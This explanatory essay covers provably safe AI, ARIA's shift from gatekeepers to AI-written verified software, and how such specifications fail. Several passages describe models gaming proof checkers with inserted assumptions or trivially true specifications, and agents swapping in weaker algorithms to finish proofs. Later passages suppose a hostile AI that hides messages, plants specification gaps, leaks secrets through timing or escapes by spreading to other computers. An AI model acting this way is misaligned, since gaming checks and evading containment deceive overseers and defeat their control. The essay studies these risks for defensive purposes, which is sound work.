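Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not, in the near term, with modelling or data. Experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning, so he doubted that adding AIs of roughly expert ability would transform these fields. If transforming them required a superintelligence, the help would come too late.

In August 2024 Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro took the opposite view in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, reporting that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs within about two years. They argued that AI could then rewrite the world's flawed software with proofs of correctness, and that people should prepare by writing formal specifications and putting the rules of mechanical engineering into a form that a machine can check. Theorem proving has since improved at least as fast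 as those researchers expected. But Dickson had already granted that point, and easier proofs do not change the term H × d. Ammann argued that AI could also help people write world models, by drafting parts of them and finding cases they had overlooked. That partly answers Dickson, since an AI might well suggest including the wind, though someone would still have to measure it.

One of Goldhaber and Omohundro's proposed projects was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet Goldhaber $10,000 against $1,000 that the project would not succeed. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design or there are fewer than three working copies. If the locks exist, experts who have seen the design get until the end of 2027 to pick one. Goldhaber later put his own chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant project combining software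 and hardware had started in the first six months. The lack of projects is evidence of little effort more than evidence that such a lock is impossible, but a lock is far simpler than anything in the 2023 paper's story about terrorists and drones.

Hatfield-Dodds develops Hypothesis, a program with about a million users that tests other software on random inputs. He likes formal verification, but he declined an offer to co-author the 2024 framework because he thought it claimed too much. The first of the three main arguments in his talk was that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many to verify. Omohundro accepted this for today's models but replied that a gatekeeper does not need to verify them, because it checks only the proof that comes with each proposed action. This answers the objection wherever someone can specify which actions are safe.

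Hatfield-Dodds's second argument was that a world model only moves the problem, since someone then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather have people list the dangers and examine them directly. Ammann replied that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can inspect them. This is an advantage, but a written assumption can still be false. More recent work treats the match between model and system as part of the evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists it among the things to check in any formal proof, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that help from AI does not remove the need for this check.

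Dickson's fifth objection was a version of this problem. A customer who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, and checking is even harder for someone using a chatbot over the internet. Ammann suggested cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These can show which program is running if the customer can trust the hardware, so inspectors would still have to check how the chips were made.

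The third argument in the talk was that verified tools are no substitute for work on the safety of general AI. Hatfield-Dodds did not think that explicit, verifiable software would outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using machine learning for those tasks. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that someone will turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, requesting the answer as commands for a robot, and running the whole process in a loop. Omohundro replied that the world's infrastructure must be able to withstand such agents. That is a reason to verify the infrastructure, but it does not make the agents themselves safe.

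Ammann agreed that the framework does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do. She recommended it for electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when someone asks whether the plan is feasible, and about powerful general AI when someone asks why it matters. Ammann did write that the framework was meant for AIs that might be able to exploit human psychology. A reader of her post on the Alignment Forum asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

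One of her proposals avoids the question by requiring the AI to prove that its answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give that answer or give none, so it could not hide a message in its choice of wording. This works for a task with a single right answer, but an engineer who asks for a bridge or a drug would usually accept many different designs.

### How to write down harm

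Even with a perfect model of the world, people would still have to decide which outcomes to forbid. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, called the distance between a specification and the world the "world-spec gap" in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025). The bet about the lock had this problem from the start. Commenters asked what counts as picking, and whether an electronic key with adjustable teeth would qualify.

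Harm is much harder to define. Hatfield-Dodds challenged readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on altering wild populations. A ban on every sequence on a list of known pathogens would miss new ones. Ammann's rule about entering cells would catch some of those, but it would also block gene therapy and does not cover crops. A rule that nobody may fall ill from the work would stop vaccine trials, because volunteers often get a fever.

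The same difficulty arises with software. A commenter on Dickson's essay asked how one could prove that a program never harms other computers. The program's author can prove what it does, but not how every other system will react. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, and the proof would have to account for every such bug.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a foolproof specification could require an exponentially long list of unacceptable behaviours. A situation with only 30 yes-or-no features can take more than a billion forms. But a short rule such as "never write outside your own memory" can cover an enormous number of cases, so the argument applies only where the bad cases have no simple feature in common. The paper proposes blocking an action if a violation is too likely under any plausible interpretation of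 the specification. This is the cautious committee's rule, applied to interpretations instead of theories. It can block every option. If one interpretation counts giving a risky treatment as harm and another counts withholding it as harm, the AI may do neither, unless someone has decided that inaction is always allowed.

Some critics conclude too much from such problems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) relies partly on the 2021 halting-problem argument about containing a superintelligence, but that argument applies only to arbitrary programs. The paper does allow that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that an incomplete specification need not be unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions available. A controller that can only open and close switches on a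 grid needs no rule about viruses. If it can also write and run programs, its designers have to consider far more ways it could do harm.

### Who decides

Ammann wanted the public to help set the acceptable risks, and saw it as an advantage that anyone can read a formal specification, but few people can. A citizens' assembly could agree that a power grid should fail at most once in a century, but experts would have to turn that into a formula, and they would make important choices along the way, such as whether a hospital losing power for a minute counts as a failure. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that once machines write and check the proofs, people are free to judge whether the theorem is the right one. A mathematician can do that for a theorem about numbers, but when the theorem is about acceptable harm, people disagree about what they want as well as about whether the formula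 expresses it.

Omohundro suggested that society could make decisions through formally verified versions of voting and similar procedures. A commenter replied that this was much less ambitious than safety. A proof that a voting system counts correctly does not show that the voters chose a specification that would prevent a bioweapon. The commenter had also worked on cryptography, where researchers took decades to define much simpler ideas.

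*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the problem to writing contracts. Nobody can write a contract for an AI that states what to do in every possible situation, so the paper draws on how societies cope with incomplete agreements. Courts, for instance, decide what a contract requires in an unforeseen case. A proof checker cannot do that, because the rule must be specified before the case arises.

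*The Specification Trap* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to keeping a specification fixed, not to having one. People could revise the specification as they learn, as they do with laws, but each revision would need a new proof and someone with the authority to make the change. A single power company may be able to manage this, but rival governments that agreed to the original specification because they did not trust each other would have to negotiate again for every change.

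## From proving the AI safe to proving what it produces

AI models improved faster than the people behind the gatekeeper plan had expected, and they became good at writing proofs. ARIA had set out in 2024 to show that a gatekeeper could keep a powerful AI within proven limits. In response to this progress, it changed its programme and now wants AI to write software that comes with a machine-checked proof. Such a proof is about the software, so it doesn't require a better understanding of the AI that wrote it.

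### ARIA changes course

The original plan included machine-learning research by a specialist team that would develop AI for the gatekeeper. ARIA (2025) intended to give a single organisation £18m for this, with applications due by 1 October 2025, but cancelled the competition close to the deadline.

Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a 28 November interview with ARIA. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities he had wanted the team to develop, whether or not ARIA funded the work. He would probably have rejected every applicant. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it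 right now?"

In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned call for projects that would use the gatekeeper in physical systems. It had wanted those projects to demonstrate a way of offering powerful AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA wrote that rapid progress had disproved one of the hypotheses behind the plan, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Anyone who can get an equally capable model elsewhere can run it without a gatekeeper. Existing projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, could continue until their planned end. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became its technical adviser.

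Ammann's second thesis for the programme, from May 2026, moved the £18m into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann judged that international agreement to keep powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It would run until the end of 2027.

The tools are for many AI agents working at once. Ammann wants the agents to share a store of models, specifications and proofs that accepts a new theorem only if its proof has been verified. Each agent could try a different approach to a proof on its own copy of the store, and the shared store would record the failed attempts.

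Much of the mathematics comes from the first plan. Ammann still wants to prove limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active research on supermartingale certificates, the kind that bounded the risk for the robot on the quay. Power grids and medical devices remain possible uses. Dalrymple said one reason for starting with software was that results come much faster there, and ARIA needed to have an effect sooner. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. Starting with software also avoids much of the dispute about world models, because proving that a firewall blocks a message doesn't require a model of a human cell.

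On 20 May 2026 ARIA offered £20m for such work. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at roughly £2.5m to £3.5m each, to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and one red team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds and verifies for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and choosing its next target. ARIA expected each blue team to have only two to four people but to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle. About eight cycles fit between September 2026 and November 2027, so computing could cost £1.6m, around half of a typical grant.

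ARIA expected to choose the first teams by the end of July and to start work on 1 September. On 3 December it was still saying on its funding page that it would announce the successful teams "in the coming months". It continued to accept applications from blue teams but had not set a date for the next round. The previous cut-off was 31 October, according to *ARIA*, a funding notice from Innovate UK Business Connect.

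### From a request to a proof

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers. With current tools, the work goes roughly as follows:

1. The person describes the task in ordinary language.
2. An AI drafts a formal specification of what must be true of the output for every input.
3. The same AI, or another one, writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
4. A proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. If it rejects the proof, the AI reads the error messages, changes the proof or the program, and tries again.
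5. People read the specification and the assumptions behind it, and decide whether they describe what the person wanted.

Dalrymple thought the proof checker could be useful in training, as well as letting people use proofs from an AI they do not trust. Developers can train a coding model by rewarding programs that pass tests, but the model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. He thought a proof checker would be much harder to fool because a proof has to cover every case.

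A model can still pass the checker without proving the requirement, by inserting a command that makes the checker assume whatever the model failed to prove, or by replacing the requirement with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues wrote software to catch both tricks when they tested models on verified code in 2025. They also worried that a model might open a comment in one part of a file and close it in another, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but no model did this. Such tricks are fairly easy to block, because the rules for a valid proof are exact and people can lock the specification before the AI starts the proof.

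### How much cheaper proofs have become

The seL4 proof took years of expert labour. Bursuc and colleagues tested how often off-the-shelf AI could do similar work on small problems, starting from a formal specification. They called this "vericoding" and collected 12,504 specifications in Lean, Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier) and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs). Solutions typically need fewer than 100 lines of code. The researchers usually gave each of nine models five attempts per task.

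| System | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

ARIA's call quotes the higher figures, which count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. A single model would have solved fewer. Bursuc and colleagues thought Lean's success rates were low because models had trained mainly on mathematical proofs rather than proofs about programs. On the easier task of completing the proof for an existing Dafny program, the best model's success rate had risen from 68% in June 2024 to 89%.

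AI had improved faster at proving mathematical theorems. Bursuc and colleagues note that in August 2025 a system called Seed-Prover solved 99.6% of miniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems on which the best result in mid-2024 had been 50%. With the help of a geometry program, it also solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AI provers have since gone well beyond competition problems.

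Verified programming improved quickly too. CLEVER is a set of 161 problems in which an AI has to write the specification, the program and the proof in Lean. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed one problem. By May 2026, the agents in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* had completed as many as 59, and their success rate reached 96% on problems where the fixed parts of the benchmark contained no mistakes. The agents also had better tools for working with Lean, so the improvement is not due to the models alone.

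An AI produces verified programs much more often when it can revise its work after verification fails. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) describes a system that does this, starting from a request in ordinary language. Compared with a single attempt, the system raised the share of programs that were both verified and consistent with the request from 5.5% to 44.5% on one benchmark and from 6.5% to 58.7% on another.

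Larger programs are harder because their parts depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects, ranging from data structures to blockchain protocols, with 2,705 specifications. An agent had 90 minutes per project to write the missing functions and prove every specification. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects. For ten projects, no agent proved every specification, even when it received working code and only had to write the proofs.

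The best agent usually failed on groups of specifications that needed the same few invariants, which it never found. Most of the work on seL4 also went into invariants. In a typical project, this agent wrote 65 lines of program and more than 1,000 lines of proof. seL4 has a similar ratio, with about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, but it is over a hundred times as long. Some agents were still writing proofs when time ran out, so more time or newer models would probably raise the scores.

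Success rates also vary greatly between benchmarks. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system for writing verified Rust succeeded in only 7.8% of its attempts at 687 programming puzzles. The best previously published figure was 5.5%.

These are all tests, but ARIA wants software that people will depend on. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, a system that comes closer to that goal. Its AI agents translate the written definition of a network protocol into a formal language, and a verified tool turns the result into C or Rust code that reads the protocol's messages. 3DGen has produced such code for 20 standard formats, including the one computers use to look up internet addresses.

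Proving something about software already in use raises another problem, because it is usually written in a language that doesn't support proofs. If a language model translates the program into Lean, the translation may behave slightly differently from the original, and the proof would then be about the wrong program. *AutoSpec* (2026) avoids this by translating Rust into Lean mechanically. It notes that existing benchmarks do not systematically test agents on real code translated this way, so agents' success rates on those benchmarks may not carry over to such code.

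### A sorting program that returns nothing

A proof checker follows exact rules, but no such rules determine whether a specification is the right one. For the sorting program, a natural first attempt is to require that the output be in order:

> For all positions i < j in the output, output[i] ≤ output[j].

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The proof takes one line, because an empty list has no pair of values that could be out of order. The checker correctly accepts the proof.

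Further requirements exclude some wrong programs but not others. Each row in the table also includes the requirements above it. The input is [2, 1, 2], and the correct output is [1, 2, 2].

| Added requirement | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [] |
| Every value in the output is in the input | [] |
| The output is as long as the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Every value in the input is in the output | [1, 1, 2] |
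| Each value appears equally often in both | None |

The last version fully determines the output, but it allows a program that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds one in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so this program would be useful only for very short lists.

AI systems do produce programs like this. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a system that verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. When the researchers ran those 52 solutions on the original tests, 44 ran out of time, two ran out of memory and six passed. In five cases that Ye and colleagues examined, an agent had replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one, and could then prove specifications it had failed to prove for the original. An agent trying to finish a proof has a reason to give up any property the specification leaves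 out, including efficiency.

### Checking a specification against what people want

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. One of his examples is a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or only the numbers that appeared once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Either reading leads to a precise specification and a sound proof.

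Experts make mistakes even when the request is clear. In another of Lahiri's examples, reviewers had labelled an AI-written specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common as "strong". It required every element of the output to be in both lists, without repeats, but did not require the output to include every common element, so an empty list would satisfy it. An automated check found the mistake.

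That check tests the specification before anyone writes a program. It starts with an input and its correct output. A specification that rejects the correct output is too strict. The check then alters the output to make several wrong versions, and scores the specification by the share of them it rejects. For the sorting example, suppose the wrong versions are [], [1, 1, 1], [1, 1, 2] and [2, 1, 2]. The requirement that the output be in order rejects only the last, so it scores 25%. The first four requirements in the table score 75% together, and all five score 100%.

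Testing is therefore still needed, but at an earlier stage. The proof covers every input, but the evidence that it proves the right theorem comes from a handful of examples. Someone has to supply the correct outputs and think of mistakes a program might realistically make.

Software can make this easier for the user. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and prompts the user to say whether a particular output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The problems were small, and Lahiri lists as one of the open challenges larger systems, where a change has to fit with everything already there.

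Estimates of how often specifications fail to capture what was intended depend on what researchers count as a failure. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

Vempaty and colleagues found a more extreme case when they rebuilt another group's system with a newer model. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its solutions to a set of simple programming problems. But 94.7% of the accepted solutions contained no requirement on the output at all, and only 1.9% mentioned a property defined in the specification. The system gave Dafny examples of correct behaviour, which Dafny assumed for the proof and left for a later run to check. Dafny still had to prove such things as that the program terminates, but it did not have to prove that the answer was right. Vempaty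 and colleagues blamed the practice of reporting a single "verified" figure and not the system, which worked as its designers intended. (A solution can also state a useful requirement without mentioning the specification, so 1.9% may be too low a count of the meaningful proofs.)

Their own system rejects any proof that does not mention the specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. A weak specification is an obvious possible cause, though some failures may have others. Their example of a weak specification is meant to describe the largest number in a list but accepts any number from zero up, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] meets it. If a system had ten components, each with an independent 11.5% chance of such a fault, the chance that all ten were sound would be about 30%.

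People are not necessarily better at this than AI. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* faulted 80 of CLEVER's reference specifications, about half of the total. People wrote all of them, and CLEVER's creators accepted the findings. The AI agents in the same study wrote specifications that seemed valid for 87% to 99% of the problems. The agents made most of those judgements themselves, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it suggests that AI can help people audit specifications as well as write them. Another 13 problems had ambiguous descriptions, which greater skill would not have resolved because the request lacked the necessary information.

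### Secure software as a defence against AI

ARIA's case for verified software starts from AI's ability to attack ordinary software. In its call for proposals, ARIA reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Another Anthropic model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Defenders have to protect every entry point because an attacker needs only one.

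ARIA thinks attackers have this advantage only because of how people currently build software. An attack over a network works by sending a program bits that make it do something its designers did not intend. If a proof rules out all such behaviour, the attacker has nothing to exploit, however capable it is. The same progress in AI that helps attackers also makes these proofs easier to produce.

The argument applies to a misaligned AI as well as to criminals who use AI. To copy itself to other computers or take control of them, such an AI would first have to get into them. ARIA's proposed targets include the software that runs AI models, and ARIA also wants proven boundaries between systems to limit the damage from any successful attack. An AI behind such a boundary would be confined as the HACMS red team was on the quadcopter. This would improve safety without requiring a theorem about the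 AI's goals.

The proofs cover only some cyberattacks. ARIA excludes those that deceive people, exploit badly configured systems, corrupt a supplier's software or use physical side effects such as a chip's power consumption. It estimates that the attacks covered account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cybercrime. The proofs also protect only those who install the verified software, and replacing the software that hospitals and power companies already use may take much longer than writing the new version.

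Verifying a firewall does not answer Yudkowsky's original question, which was whether an AI's goals would remain good as it improved itself, because an AI with harmful goals can also write a correct firewall. Such an AI can also do harm in work that nobody has a specification for, such as advising a government or planning research. Hatfield-Dodds had made a similar objection to verified tools in general. Containment helps less as people give AI more to do, because a company that lets an agent use its email, bank accounts and code has already permitted many of the actions the agent could use to do harm.

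The proof checker makes it safe to accept a proof from a hostile AI, but the workflow still depends on AI because an AI usually drafts the specification too. A careless AI omits requirements more or less at random, and a few tests may reveal the gap. A hostile AI could deliberately omit a requirement so that it could exploit the gap later, and choose one whose absence reviewers were unlikely to notice. It could also write a program that meets the specification but leaks secrets through the timing of its replies, if the specification does not cover timing. ARIA intends the red team to look for gaps like these, but expects the team to rely heavily on AI as well.

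In the second thesis, Ammann assumes that AI can speed up verification without anyone having to trust it blindly, but acknowledges that how much it helps will depend on how aligned and reliable the models are. One of the thesis's open questions is whether to assume that the leading models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". If they do, people have a few years to secure important software with their help. Otherwise, a proof checker will still reject every false proof, but it cannot make an AI work on the proofs people need or point out a requirement they forgot.
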